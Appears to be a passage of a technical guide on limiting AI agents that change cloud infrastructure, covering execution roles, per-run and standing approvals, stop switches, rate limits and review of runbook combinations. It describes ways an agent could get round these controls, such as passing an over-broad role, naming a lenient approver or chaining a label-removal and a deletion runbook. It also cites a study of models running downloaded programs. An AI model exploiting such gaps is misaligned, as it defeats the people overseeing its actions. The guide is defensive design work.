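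Denying a permission also produces better evidence of continued use than deactivating a key. When a program tries to use a denied permission, AWS identifies the caller and records the refusal, so the team can see that something still needs the access. A request with a deactivated key fails before AWS has identified the sender. AWS leaves unauthenticated attempts out of its usage records, so the team has to rely on alarms and complaints to learn that a key is still needed.

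The execution role's permissions need as much thought as the runbook's steps. AWS uses one operation, `UpdateAccessKey`, to deactivate and reactivate a key, so IAM can't let a role do only the first, and the runbook's fixed steps have to prevent reactivation. IAM can restrict which policies a role attaches, however, so the company can write a few deny policies in advance and let the execution role attach and detach only those. A role that can rewrite a longer policy to remove a grant can also add permissions to it, so the last runbook opens a pull request and leaves the decision to a person.

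If somebody needs the grant again, they should restore only that grant, because restoring the whole saved policy could also undo changes administrators have made since.

### Watching for damage after a revocation

*Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes an outage caused by deleting credentials too soon. Engineers at Cloudflare, which runs websites' network services, were replacing the credentials that its storage product, R2, used to reach its own disks. They left one option out of a command, so the new credentials went to a development copy instead of production. They then deleted the old ones, which production was still using. The deletion took time to spread through the storage system, so everything seemed normal for an hour. Then, for 67 minutes, all attempts to save data and about 35% of attempts to read it failed.

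A check straight after the deletion would have found nothing wrong, which is a good reason to watch the alarms for a day. The engineers took 58 minutes to find the cause, and in the meantime they installed another set of credentials in the wrong place. If they had disabled the old credentials before deleting them, they could have switched them back on. That would probably have ended the outage without a diagnosis, although the change would also have taken time to spread. Cloudflare now requires staff to confirm in the logs that production is using the new credential before they delete the previous one.

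Disabling something can also cause an outage. Six weeks earlier, a Cloudflare employee responding to a report of a phishing site stored on R2 took an action that switched off R2's production gateway for 59 minutes. Cloudflare blamed human error and inadequate checks. Being able to reverse a change shortens an outage but doesn't prevent it, so the disabling runbook needs its preconditions even though it deletes nothing.

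Even a day of monitoring will miss a monthly report or a yearly audit. AWS's guidance on reviewing agents' permissions recommends regular reviews by people, who may know that an unused permission is needed for upcoming work. An agent can help by looking for such reasons outside the usage records, in the recovery plan, the audit calendar and old tickets. It might report that a role has been idle for 140 days, that staff last used it in the annual recovery drill, and that the next drill is in November. It can also suggest disabling a key on a Tuesday morning, when the owner is at work, instead of late on a Friday. The owner decides whether the role is still needed, and the code checks whether the finding meets the conditions.

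If the role is needed, an administrator should exempt it. AWS's *Manage an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer* explains how to exclude labelled users and roles from the search for unused access. An agent can safely be allowed to add a keep label to a disk, as long as it can't remove one, because an unnecessary label costs the company $8 a month. A label that exempts a credential is more dangerous because it could protect a former employee's key from every later clean-up. A person should add that label, and it should expire.

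### Keeping a way back in

Revoking access can also remove the access someone needs to reverse the revocation. Companies keep emergency accounts for when ordinary sign-in fails. These accounts may go unused for years, so any rule based on last use will select them. Other cases are harder to foresee. The only administrator who can reactivate keys may use a role that has been idle for months, or the saved policies may be in storage that only a disabled role can read. Restoring a disabled recovery role may be easy on a normal day but not during a disaster, when the role is needed.

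The list of exempt identities protects only the accounts that the team thought to include, so the runbook also checks that two recovery administrators have signed in recently. A recent sign-in shows that they have access, but not that they can undo a revocation, so they should occasionally practise doing that on a test account.

A denial can also expire on its own, unlike the deactivation of a key. AWS gives an example of a policy that blocks a user only between two dates. If the first denial for each role lasts a week, any lockout it causes ends after that week, even if nobody can sign in to remove the denial. The runbook can then apply a longer denial.

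### Google's playbook for unused permissions

Google sells an automated version of this work as part of Security Command Center Enterprise, its security product for large customers. Google Cloud's *Automate IAM recommendations using playbooks* describes a playbook, Google's term for an automated workflow, that finds identities used by programs and removes permissions they don't need. The playbook is off by default. After an administrator turns it on, a person must approve or decline each removal unless someone changes the `remediation_mode` setting from Manual to Automatic.

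These are good defaults, and manual mode suits a company that is still learning how often the recommendations are wrong. Automatic mode is much riskier here than it would be for the invented runbook, because Google's instructions include no step for notifying the owner, saving a copy of the old permissions or disabling them for a period before removing them. A recovery role idle for 90 days could lose its permissions before anyone who knows its purpose hears about the change.

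The administrator also has to give the playbook's identity the `resourcemanager.organizations.setIamPolicy` permission, which, as Google points out, lets it change the permissions of any user in the organisation. The identity could therefore grant access as well as remove it. Only the playbook's steps prevent that, so anyone who can edit the playbook or obtain the identity's credentials has the same power. An AI agent should have no permission to edit the playbook or change its mode.

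Every project must have at least one Owner, the role with the widest control over it. Google's recommender guards against one kind of lockout by never suggesting the removal of the last Owner. But it only counts Owners, without checking whether the remaining one still works at the company.

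## From the agent's request to the executed action: identity, approval and limits

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete a staging volume that no server has used for 41 days. The agent calls the deletion tool with the volume's identifier. The MCP server checks the identifier and sends Systems Manager a request to start the runbook. The outcome depends on whose permissions the run uses.

### Permission to start and permission to delete

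By default, a run has the permissions of whoever started it, according to AWS's *Run an automated operation powered by Systems Manager Automation*. The agent would therefore need permission to delete volumes before it could use the deletion runbook, and with that permission it could skip the runbook and send a DeleteVolume request itself.

AWS recommends using an execution role instead and calls this delegated administration. In its example, a runbook uses a role to restart servers for a user who has no access to them. Runs longer than 12 hours need a role because a user's temporary session expires after that.

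The agent's identity needs two permission statements, shown here with descriptions in place of the full resource identifiers:

```json
[
  { "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ssm:StartAutomationExecution",
    "Resource": "<version 3 of the deletion runbook>" },
  { "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "iam:PassRole",
    "Resource": "<the runbook's execution role>",
    "Condition": { "StringEquals":
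      { "iam:PassedToService": "ssm.amazonaws.com" } } }
]
```

The agent has two permissions, which let it start one version of one runbook and pass one role to Systems Manager. Neither permission gives the agent access to volumes. The role it passes, called the execution role, has its own permissions policy, which might allow it to read volumes, create snapshots and delete volumes with a staging label. The role also has a trust policy, which states who can assume it. The trust policy should name Systems Manager and leave out the agent, which could otherwise assume the role directly and bypass the runbook.

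The arrangement fails if the caller can choose the role. Suppose the account still has a role from an old migration that can delete any volume, and the `iam:PassRole` statement in the agent's policy has an asterisk where the execution role's name should be. The agent can then start the approved runbook under the migration role. If the runbook relied on its usual role to keep it away from production, that protection is gone. Besides setting a fixed role in the runbook, as recommended earlier, the team should name only that role in the agent's policy.

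This mistake is easy to copy from documentation. In August 2026, AWS told administrators connecting a second account to its operations agent to add an `iam:PassRole` permission that covers every role in the account and limits only which service can receive the role. That scope may be acceptable for an administrator but is too broad for an agent.

When a run starts, IAM checks the agent's identity but not the engineer's. The MCP server therefore has to identify the engineer through the company's sign-in system and check that this person may request deletions. AWS announced IAM for Agents in December 2026. It gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, as ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports. A policy can then treat an agent differently from the engineer who runs it, but the server still has to find out whose request the agent is carrying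 out.

### AWS's directed actions

AWS Ops Agent allows more than a catalogue of runbooks does, but not open access. Since August 2026, an operator has been able to ask it to make a change without a runbook, called a directed action. The customer registers a role in each account where the agent may act, and turns the feature on separately.

AWS's ready-made policy for that role is very broad, but Takayama quotes AWS as saying that the role only sets the maximum permissions and the agent never operates with all of them. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy, which limits the role's permissions to the approved operation and resources. AWS builds the session policy from its own list of supported operations.

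If $R$ is the set of actions the role allows, $S$ the set AWS supports and $A$ the set the operator has approved, the credentials permit at most

$R \cap S \cap A$

The agent also refuses some operations, including deletions, whatever the role and the operator allow.

Takayama tried two repairs in a demonstration application. In the first, a missing network route had cut the application off from the internet. The agent proposed adding the route, Takayama pressed Approve, and the application recovered. The second was the firewall repair described earlier. The role's policy allowed that change, but AWS's list didn't include it. The table adds two cases that follow from AWS's rules.

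| Proposed change | Does the role allow it? | Does AWS support it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the missing route | Yes | Yes | Runs after approval |
| Add the firewall rule | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Add the route under a narrower role | No | Yes | Fails, even after approval |
| Delete a server | Yes | Makes no difference | The agent refuses |

One trial on a demonstration application confirms that the restrictions work as AWS describes, but it provides little evidence of how often the agent proposes the right repair.

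The customer can narrow the role but can't add to AWS's list, which AWS can extend without the customer's agreement. If AWS starts supporting firewall rules, an agent with the ready-made policy will be able to propose them at once, and the operator's approval will be the only remaining check. A company can keep its set of operations stable by writing its own policy for the role.

A session policy is also looser than a runbook's parameters. It limits the agent to an operation and its resources, but not necessarily to the request the operator saw. For example, permission to add a route to one routing table could cover routes to many destinations. So the agent's own software has to make sure the request it sends matches the one on the screen.

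AWS limits cloud requests from the agent's sandbox to reads, so a script there can't make a change that an operator rejected. In November 2026, AWS documented an expanded set of directed actions in outside services such as GitHub, ServiceNow and PagerDuty. An AWS session policy can't restrict a GitHub credential, so the permissions of each connection matter more in these services.

### Exact approvals, broader approvals and staged plans

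AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes the data structure that carries an operator's answer back to AWS when the agent pauses for approval. It identifies the approval request and the paused tool call, and records the action as APPROVED or REJECTED. It can also include the text of the button the operator pressed. AWS's examples are "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject", so an operator may have more than one way to approve.

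AWS doesn't define there how much a broader approval covers. Both kinds of approval have the same value, APPROVED, and the button text is optional. An operator who wants to approve one change should choose the exact version. A company should test the broader version in a test account before anyone uses it in production, to see what it permits, because it could turn a decision about one route into permission for several. A team that builds its own approval step should store the scope as a required field with a defined meaning.

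Repairs often need several changes. In December 2026, AWS documented mitigation plans, which an operator runs one stage at a time in a chat with the agent. A plan can include manual steps, and the operator can stop it or roll back its changes. According to AWS, before anyone approves an action, the agent shows the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it. The agent also checks that the action is safe to apply, and confirms afterwards that the fault is gone.

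Suppose a plan first adds a route and then restarts six servers. If the route restores the service, the operator can skip the restarts. A runbook can branch in a similar way, but only where its author foresaw the choice. However, colleagues have already reviewed the runbook's steps during working hours, whereas the agent writes a mitigation plan during the incident, and the first person to review it may be an engineer just woken by the alarm.

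### Azure's run modes and borrowed permissions

Azure SRE Agent can be set to review mode, where it proposes a change and waits for a person to press Approve or Deny, or to autonomous mode, where it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve changes.

The defaults are confusing. A new agent starts in review mode, but this is only a fallback. Each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own mode, which defaults to autonomous. An administrator who saw "Review" when creating the agent could later add a response plan that lets it restart production servers without approval. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, so a customer who follows that advice has to change the setting in each plan.

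In Review mode, the approval buttons appear only for changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send an email or post to a chat channel without approval, unless the customer adds a separate control.

The agent normally acts under a managed identity, an Azure identity created for it. At the lower of two permission levels, that identity can do little more than read. If someone asks the agent to scale up an application, it can ask to use an administrator's permissions, as Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains. The administrator authorises the request, and the agent makes the change with the administrator's credentials, then returns to its own identity. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* says the button changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions" so that the administrator can tell the two kinds of request apart.

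If the managed identity can't change a resource, the agent has to ask a person even in autonomous mode. Azure's permission system enforces this requirement, so changing a response plan's mode doesn't remove it.

The disadvantage is that the administrator lends broad access. The prompt shows the scope, which in Microsoft's example is `management.azure.com`, the address through which customers manage Azure resources of every kind. Because an AWS session policy covers only one operation on named resources, Azure customers depend much more than AWS customers on the provider's software to use the borrowed credentials only for the command on the screen. A company can reduce the risk by choosing approvers whose permissions cover only the systems they look after.

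### One approval for many runs, or one for each

Suppose a person is asked to approve each run of the deletion runbook. At 200 deletions a month, the approver will soon have seen hundreds of nearly identical requests, almost all of them correct, and will have little reason to study the next one. He and Yu (2026) warn of this approval fatigue in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, a design for controlling agents that change infrastructure, especially where operators have to read an agent's raw reasoning or loosely defined tool calls. They don't measure it, but it's a reasonable worry about any long series of similar prompts.

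A standing approval avoids the prompts but lets the agent repeat a wrong judgement. For example, the agent might start to treat the finance team's disks as abandoned, so that 5 of its 50 deletions a week are wrong. If the first complaint comes after three weeks, the runbook has deleted 15 disks that someone needed. An approver who caught nine in ten of the mistakes would have let through one or two. An approver who had stopped reading the prompts and caught only one in ten would have let through 13 or 14, and the company would believe that a person had checked every deletion.

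Even a careful approver can repeat the agent's mistake. If both wrongly believe that the finance team has moved to another system, the approver can review 15 deletions separately and make the same error each time. An approver from the finance team would be more useful than a second infrastructure engineer.

Microsoft suggests moving to autonomy gradually. The customer watches the agent in review mode for two to four weeks, identifies the patterns that its reviewers consistently approve, and makes those autonomous. This works better for an hourly task than for a weekly one, which would produce only two to four approvals in that time. Consistent approval also doesn't prove that anyone checked the requests, because a reviewer who approves without reading will be consistent too. Before changing the mode, the team should check the results of the runs, for instance by asking owners whether they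 have missed anything.

Some operations should still require a person's approval, however good the record is. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* recommends this for actions that are hard to reverse and could do meaningful damage, such as production deployments, changes to network security rules and role assignments. Azure SRE Agent can assign roles if its identity has permission to, and in autonomous mode it would do so without approval. A customer who accepts Microsoft's advice should not give the agent that permission.

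AWS's Greenlight service, announced in December 2026, is another proposed replacement for individual approvals. According to Inside IT, it is meant to derive fixed rules from business processes, security policies and the agent's past behaviour, and to enforce them outside the agent's environment. Rules from a written policy resemble a standing approval, but rules from past behaviour need more care because they could preserve mistakes that approvers missed.

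Approver fatigue is another reason to give the deletion runbook the standing approval recommended earlier. NAT gateway deletions happen only twice a month, so an engineer can check the network before answering each prompt.

### Tying an approval to one request

Systems Manager can pause a run that needs approval. The runbook's author adds a step called `aws:approve`, and the run waits there until the named approvers respond, as AWS's *Run an automation that requires approvals* explains. Each approval applies to one run whose parameters are already set, so the agent can't reuse it to delete a different volume.

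In AWS's example, the caller supplies the list of approvers as a parameter. This is a flaw when the caller is an AI agent, because the agent could name a lenient approver or an identity whose credentials it holds. The runbook's author should write the approvers into the runbook instead, and the agent's identity should not have permission to send the approval signal.

The approval request remains valid for seven days, so the runbook must run its last tests of the live volume after the approval step. Systems Manager lets a caller choose a numbered version of the runbook, the default version at the time of the run, or the latest version. If a standing approval refers to the latest version, anyone who can edit the runbook can change what the company has approved.

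He and Yu's design ties an approval to more of the circumstances. The agent has no infrastructure credentials and can only submit a proposal. A compiler turns the proposal into a contract, which is a structured description of the action and its target, preconditions and rollback. Another program collects the evidence and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the evidence does. When the proposal has passed the required reviews, a trusted service signs a certificate. A separate program, the broker, has the power to act and checks the certificate immediately before acting.

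Without its risk score and record of reviews, the certificate is

$\Omega = \langle C, H(E), ID_{\text{exec}}, T_{\text{valid}}, P_{\text{ver}}, \rho_{\text{rev}}, \sigma \rangle$

where $\sigma$ is the signature. The table applies the other parts to the deletion of one volume.

| Part | Value in the example | A change that makes the broker refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Contract $C$ | Runbook version 3, one volume's identifier | The agent substitutes another volume |
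| Evidence digest $H(E)$ | Log search, labels and the owner's reply | An engineer has attached the volume since |
| Execution identity $ID_{\text{exec}}$ | The staging deletion role | The run would use another role |
| Validity window $T_{\text{valid}}$ | 14:00 to 15:00 | The action would start at 15:05 |
| Policy version $P_{\text{ver}}$ | Clean-up policy 12 | The company has published policy 13 |
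| Revocation epoch $\rho_{\text{rev}}$ | 7 | The security team has raised the number to 8 |

The revocation epoch is a counter that lets a company cancel many outstanding certificates at once. The broker compares the epoch in the certificate with the current one and refuses the request if they differ. The design by He and Yu includes the version of the company's policy but has no separate field for the runbook's version, so a team that adapts it has to put the runbook's version in the contract, as the example does.

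An approval can expire during a long runbook. If a run starts at 14:50 and the snapshot takes 40 minutes, the deletion happens at 15:30, half an hour after the approval expired. The broker or the runbook itself therefore has to check the certificate again just before the deletion. A standing approval can take the same form, with a range of permitted parameters instead of one volume and an expiry date months away.

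Some proposals can run without human approval. He and Yu score each contract for blast radius, added privileges, data sensitivity, irreversibility and uncertainty, and the score helps determine how the contract is reviewed. Restarting a server that stores no data needs only an automatic policy check. A rollback also needs approval from a group of automated validators, and a firewall change needs approval from both the validators and people. The design prohibits agents from deleting audit logs.

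In a test with 500 example contracts, each submitted five times, a prototype sent 68.2% fewer actions to people than a queue in which a person approves everything. Its choice of review type matched the choice of human experts in 96.8% of cases. The broker's check took about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave it out. But the prototype ran on one workstation and only simulated the changes, so these figures are a poor guide to a company's production systems.

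The prototype also admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4%. At that rate, a deletion service running 200 times a month would delete about one wrong volume every five weeks. This error rate is tolerable with a snapshot, but it is more than six times the break-even rate worked out earlier for deletions without one. A certificate proves that the approved action is the one that runs, but not that the evidence is true. He and Yu acknowledge that an authorised source could sign false evidence or a person under pressure could approve a careless change.

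### Limits on speed and errors

When a request starts one runbook on many targets, the caller can use Systems Manager's rate controls to set how many targets AWS works on at once and how many runs may fail before it stops launching new ones. The example in AWS's *Run automated operations at scale* allows 10 targets at a time and stops at 25% errors. For 312 volumes, 25% is 78 failures, so a small fixed number is safer than a percentage.

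Even a strict error threshold doesn't stop runs that are already under way. If ten deletions are in progress and one fails, AWS can hold back the next target, but the other nine have already started. Working on one volume at a time avoids this but means waiting for each snapshot in turn. The limits also apply separately in each account and region, so a request that covers three accounts in two regions, with a limit of 10, can work on 60 volumes at once.

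These controls don't help if the agent starts 200 runs for one volume each, because each run is a separate request. AWS's quota of 100 simultaneous runs, or up to 500 if the customer opts in to automatic scaling, is far too high to protect a company's disks. The MCP server should count runs across all of the agent's tasks and refuse requests above, say, 10 an hour or 25 a day. It should also set the rate controls itself.

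A wrong deletion doesn't count as a failed run, so restore requests are a better signal of wrong deletions than the error threshold. If owners ask for two volumes back in the same week, the server could suspend the runbook's standing approval until someone finds out why.

For operations that cause visible faults, the caller can attach an alarm from CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and AWS stops the run if the alarm goes off. For example, if a runbook restarts 20 web servers in turn, an alarm on failed customer requests might stop it after the third. The alarm would not go off if a runbook deleted a disk that nobody needs until the end of the year.

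### The stop switch

Delta Air Lines built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Cutting off the agent isn't enough for runbooks, because Systems Manager carries out the steps and will continue any run that has already started. Runs awaiting approval also stay pending, so a manager who hasn't heard about the incident could approve one several days later.

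A stop switch for a catalogue therefore has to do several things:

- **Block new runs.** An explicit denial in IAM stops the agent from starting any runbook.
- **Stop current runs.** The switch should cancel runs in progress and those waiting for approval. A denial on the execution role catches any that it misses, at their next request to AWS.
- **Cancel outstanding approvals.** Raising the revocation epoch does this in He and Yu's design. If the broker can't obtain the current number, it refuses high-risk actions.

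In the design by He and Yu, a company can also suspend actions of one kind or in one region. If the deletion runbook has a fault, the team can suspend deletions while the agent continues to restart servers.

Runbook authors should plan for a run that stops halfway. The deletion runbook is safe to stop at almost any point, because until its last steps the worst result is an unnecessary snapshot. But if a runbook replaces a database password, using the stop switch after the password changes and before the application is updated causes an outage. The runbook should keep the old password working until the application has switched to the new one, and the team should practise stopping the runbook at each step in a test account.

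## Reviewing the catalogue

A standing approval covers hundreds of runs that nobody will look at one by one, so reviewers have to find a runbook's faults before the first run. They also have to notice when something the approval relied on changes.

### From proposal to approval

The best person to propose a runbook is usually an engineer who already does the task by hand and knows the exceptions. Two other people review it. The owner of the affected service checks whether the runbook would pick the right targets, and a security reviewer checks what a caller could make it do.

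1. The author submits the code, any scripts it calls, the tool description, the execution role's policies, the undo runbook and the output of a dry run.
2. Software looks for common faults, such as a parameter with no pattern or an asterisk in the role's policy where a resource's name should be.
3. The service owner reads the steps and asks the users of some of the listed disks whether they still need them.
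4. The security reviewer looks for the most harmful value that each parameter accepts, then works out what the role could do if the runbook's own checks failed.
5. Someone other than the author runs the tests in a test account, including the undo step.
6. Both reviewers sign the form. A deployment pipeline that the agent can't change publishes the approved file and gives the agent permission to start that version.

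Checking a sample of the dry run's output will expose a faulty query but will probably miss rare exceptions. If three of the 312 disks in the earlier example are still needed, a random sample of 20 will miss all three about 82% of the time.

In most of the tests, the tester should try to make the runbook do something wrong. After each one, the tester should confirm that the volume still exists, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened.

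| Test of the deletion runbook | Required result |
|---|---|
| No identifier, an empty one, or two at once | The server rejects the call |
| A name, `old-test-disk`, instead of an identifier | The server rejects the call |
| An extra parameter that turns off the snapshot | The server rejects the call |
| A production volume | The runbook refuses |
| A staging volume detached 29 days ago | The runbook refuses |
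| A log search that returns nothing | The runbook stops |
| A snapshot that fails | The runbook stops |
| A volume that a server uses briefly during the snapshot | The runbook refuses at its second check |
| A direct DeleteVolume request from the agent's identity | AWS denies it |
| An attempt by the agent's identity to edit the runbook | AWS denies it |

Blank values need a test because a missing value can have an effect nobody knows about. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) describes how Google's staff left one field of an internal tool blank when they set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. The system filled in a fixed term of one year, then deleted the private cloud when the term ended, without notifying UniSuper. Recovery took several days.

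The staff had followed Google's control procedures, and a test on the day of the deployment would probably have passed. When a runbook creates a resource, reviewers should therefore read back all of the resource's settings, including any expiry date.

### A completed review form

This form covers the invented company's runbook for deleting one staging volume.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runbook | `delete_unused_volume`, version 3 |
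| Author | Storage engineer |
| Reviewers | Owner of the staging environment; security engineer |
| Purpose | Delete one staging volume detached for at least 30 days, after a snapshot |
| Parameter | `volume_id`: one identifier, no default |
| Fixed in the code | 30-day wait, snapshot, execution role |
| Role can | Read volumes and the detachment log, create snapshots, delete volumes labelled staging |
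| Role can't | Delete snapshots, change a volume's labels |
| Worst result of one run | Loss of a volume that someone needs; 2 hours to restore |
| Undo | `restore_volume`, tested on a 100 GB disk; snapshots last 13 months |
| Dry run | 6 volumes listed; their owners need none of them |
| Limits in the server | 10 runs an hour, 25 a day |
| Conflicts | Any runbook that changes environment or keep labels, or deletes snapshots |
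| Tests | All passed |
| Decision | Per-run approval for 30 runs, then standing approval |
| Approval ends | After 3 months, unless the reviewers renew it |

A form in a shared folder doesn't stop an agent from starting something that hasn't been approved. The Agentic AI Lens, AWS's guidance for systems built on agents, lists 150 recommended practices in *Appendix A*. One of them, *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, is to keep a registry of each tool's approved version, permissions, review date and expiry date, and to block any tool that isn't in it.

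AgentCore Gateway, AWS's service for connecting agents to tools, makes a new tool available immediately to every agent that can reach the gateway. To prevent this, an administrator has to add a policy that denies access by default, and should do so before adding the first tool.

### What an approval covers

Systems Manager creates a new version whenever somebody edits a runbook, and AWS lets customers make any version the default, including an old one. An approval should name a version number. Otherwise it could cover a version the team had withdrawn because of a fault. The agent's identity should not have permission to edit or publish runbooks or change the default version.

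Changing a default or widening a pattern creates a new action, which needs a new review however small the edit. For example, cutting the waiting period from 30 days to 0 changes only one number, but it lets the agent delete all 15 of the hypothetical company's detached staging volumes instead of 6. Even a stricter pattern needs testing, because it could exclude the shorter identifiers of the oldest volumes.

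The runbook's effects can also change while its version number stays the same. A step may call a script or Command document that the team stores separately. If the step is set to use a document's latest version, an option described in AWS's *Running commands using a specific document version*, it runs whatever somebody last saved. If two runbooks share an execution role and an engineer adds permissions to it for one of them, the other gains them too, so each runbook should have its own role.

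The tool description affects which runbook the model chooses. If someone shortens "staging volume that has been detached for at least 30 days" to "unused disk", the agent may start the runbook for many more requests. A description can also be deliberately misleading. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) calls this tool squatting and proposes that only administrators should register tools.

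Replacing the model can change what an agent does with the same tools. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked several models to download and run a program, a common way of installing malware. When asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the sequence in all 39 trials and completed it in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison that varied only the installed skills, compliance was highest with none installed, so the model mattered more than the skills.

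A team can save a digest of each script, role policy and tool description, check daily that the digests still match, and suspend the approval if one doesn't. When the model changes, the team should give the new model a few dozen written requests, including vague ones such as "remove the unused disks", and check which runbooks and volumes it picks.

### Runbooks that are unsafe together

Suppose one runbook removes the label `keep=true` from a disk, for owners who no longer need the protection. Another deletes detached staging disks that lack the label. Reviewers could reasonably approve each one on its own.

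An engineer then asks the agent to free some storage. The deletion runbook blocks the deletion of one disk because of its label, so the agent uses the first runbook to remove the label, then runs the deletion again and succeeds. Both runbooks work as designed, but together they delete a disk that its owner had protected.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking components separately can't rule this out. Let $u_1$ be removing the label, $u_2$ deleting an unlabelled disk, and $f$ deleting a protected disk. The closure $\text{cl}(A)$ is everything an agent can eventually do with the abilities in $A$. Here

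$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$

The two abilities lead to $f$ only when combined. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have long known about such combinations. They are also common in ordinary work. Of the 900 multi-tool task records that Spera examined, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results.

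To find risky pairs of runbooks, reviewers can list what each one reads before it acts and what it changes, then look for anything that one runbook changes and another reads.

| Runbook | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detach a volume | Only the identifier | Attachment |
| Remove a keep label | Only the identifier | Keep label |
| Delete an unused volume | Attachment, detachment date, both labels | The volume; creates a snapshot |
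| Delete a snapshot | Only the identifier | The snapshot |
| Restore a volume | The snapshot | Creates a volume |

Detaching a volume and removing a keep label both affect the deletion runbook's checks. Deleting a snapshot conflicts with restoring a volume, so the list has to include undo runbooks. The comparison also flags deleting and restoring a volume, but that pair is harmless because the snapshot exists so that a deleted volume can be restored.

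The team can leave one runbook of a risky pair out of the catalogue or require a person's approval for it. It can also change a check, for instance by making the deletion runbook wait 14 days after anyone removes a keep label.

Three of AWS's ready-made runbooks are risky in combination. One detaches a volume from a server, another deletes a volume after checking only that it isn't in use, and the third deletes a snapshot. An agent that could start all three on any volume could detach a working server's data disk, delete it and then delete its backup snapshot.

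Conventional automation can fail in the same way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage that began with two copies of a program that applied plans listing the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One copy was running very late and replaced a new plan with an old one, because it relied on an outdated check that its plan was newer. The other copy then deleted that old plan during a cleanup, even though it was now in use, which removed every address for the service in one AWS region. Customers had trouble connecting to DynamoDB for nearly three hours, and some other services had problems until the following afternoon.

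The clean-up selected plans by age. If it never read which plan was in use, comparing what each runbook reads with what others change would not have linked the clean-up to the late update. Reviewers should therefore also flag runbooks that change the same thing, and ask what happens if two copies of one runbook run at the same time.

An agent can also pass information along without changing anything in the cloud. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, with permission for each step. The paper's software attaches limits to each piece of data and never relaxes them as the data moves between tools. Reviewers can look for the same problem by noting what each runbook returns to the agent and where it sends its parameters.

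### How many pairs a team can review

A catalogue of $n$ runbooks contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 190 for 20 runbooks and 19,900 for 200. At five minutes a pair, reviewing every pair takes about 16 hours for the smaller catalogue and about 1,660 hours, most of a working year, for the larger one. Adding one runbook creates 20 new pairs in the smaller catalogue and 200 in the larger.

Software can reduce the work, but it produces many false alarms. Wang and colleagues collected 1,520 skills from a public registry, of which 651 passed their safety rules individually. A scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills for a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out. People checked 200 of the flagged combinations and found that about 18% were real risks, after weighting for how common each type was.

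If a scanner flagged the same share of runbook pairs, reviewers would have to examine about 42 pairs in the smaller catalogue and 4,400 in the larger. The true share could be lower, because runbooks have fixed steps, or higher, because a company's runbooks often act on the same disks and servers.

Checking runbooks in pairs also misses dangers that need three runbooks. The team can instead check the whole catalogue at once with Spera's closure, which never shrinks as the team adds runbooks. If that closure contains nothing forbidden, no smaller group of runbooks can reach anything forbidden either. A computer can calculate the closure quickly, but it will find only the interactions that somebody has described in its rules.

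A few dozen runbooks is a sensible limit for a catalogue that people review by hand. A company that needs 200 could divide them into ten catalogues of 20, which have only 1,900 pairs of runbooks to review in total. This works only if each catalogue acts on separate resources. Giving the runbooks to ten different agents isn't enough, because one agent could remove a disk's label and another could then delete the disk.

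### Regular reviews and retirement

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, part of the Agentic AI Lens, argues that automated scans and human reviews are both necessary. Scans can cover every role every day, but AWS warns that on their own they produce findings that nobody acts on. People can judge whether a permission still has a purpose, but they review too rarely to catch changes in time.

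Suppose the deletion runbook fails because its role can't delete an incomplete snapshot, and an engineer gives the role permission to delete snapshots. A scan can report the change within minutes, but a quarterly review might not catch it for weeks, leaving the backups exposed. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns about permissions that staff add after an error and never remove.

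A scan could also show that the restore runbook's role has never used its permission to create volumes. A person would know that nobody has needed to restore a disk yet, and that removing the permission would break the undo step.

AWS recommends reviewing high-risk agents more often than low-risk ones. A company might review its deletion and access runbooks every three months and its server restart runbook once a year. Reviewers can use run records to see how often each runbook ran and how many deletions people reversed. They should also ask the owners of exempt disks and accounts whether each exemption is still necessary.

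Removing unused runbooks makes later reviews easier. Retiring 5 of 20 cuts the number of pairs of runbooks from 190 to 105. But a runbook for recovering from a disaster may go unused for years, so reviewers should ask an unused runbook's owner about it before removing it.

AWS recommends automatically removing tools whose review date has passed. This is reasonable for a clean-up runbook, since a delay costs only some storage fees. But if the restore runbook expired on the day someone needed it, the company would be unable to reverse a deletion that it otherwise could have. For recovery runbooks, the system should warn the owner and require a person's approval for each run until the review is complete.

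To retire a runbook, the team removes its tool from the server, withdraws the agent's permission to start it and deletes its role once no run is in progress. The team should keep the code, the approval form and the undo runbook as long as anyone might need to reverse an old run. For volume deletion, that means until the last snapshot expires, 13 months after the last run.

### Limits that a vendor can change

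A company can review its own runbooks carefully and still rely on a list that its provider edits. For example, AWS's operations agent makes changes using a role that has a standard policy. The first version of the policy that AWS published, on 23 June 2026, allowed ten named operations, such as changing a database's settings, and none was a direct deletion. On 19 August, AWS replaced it with the much broader version described earlier.

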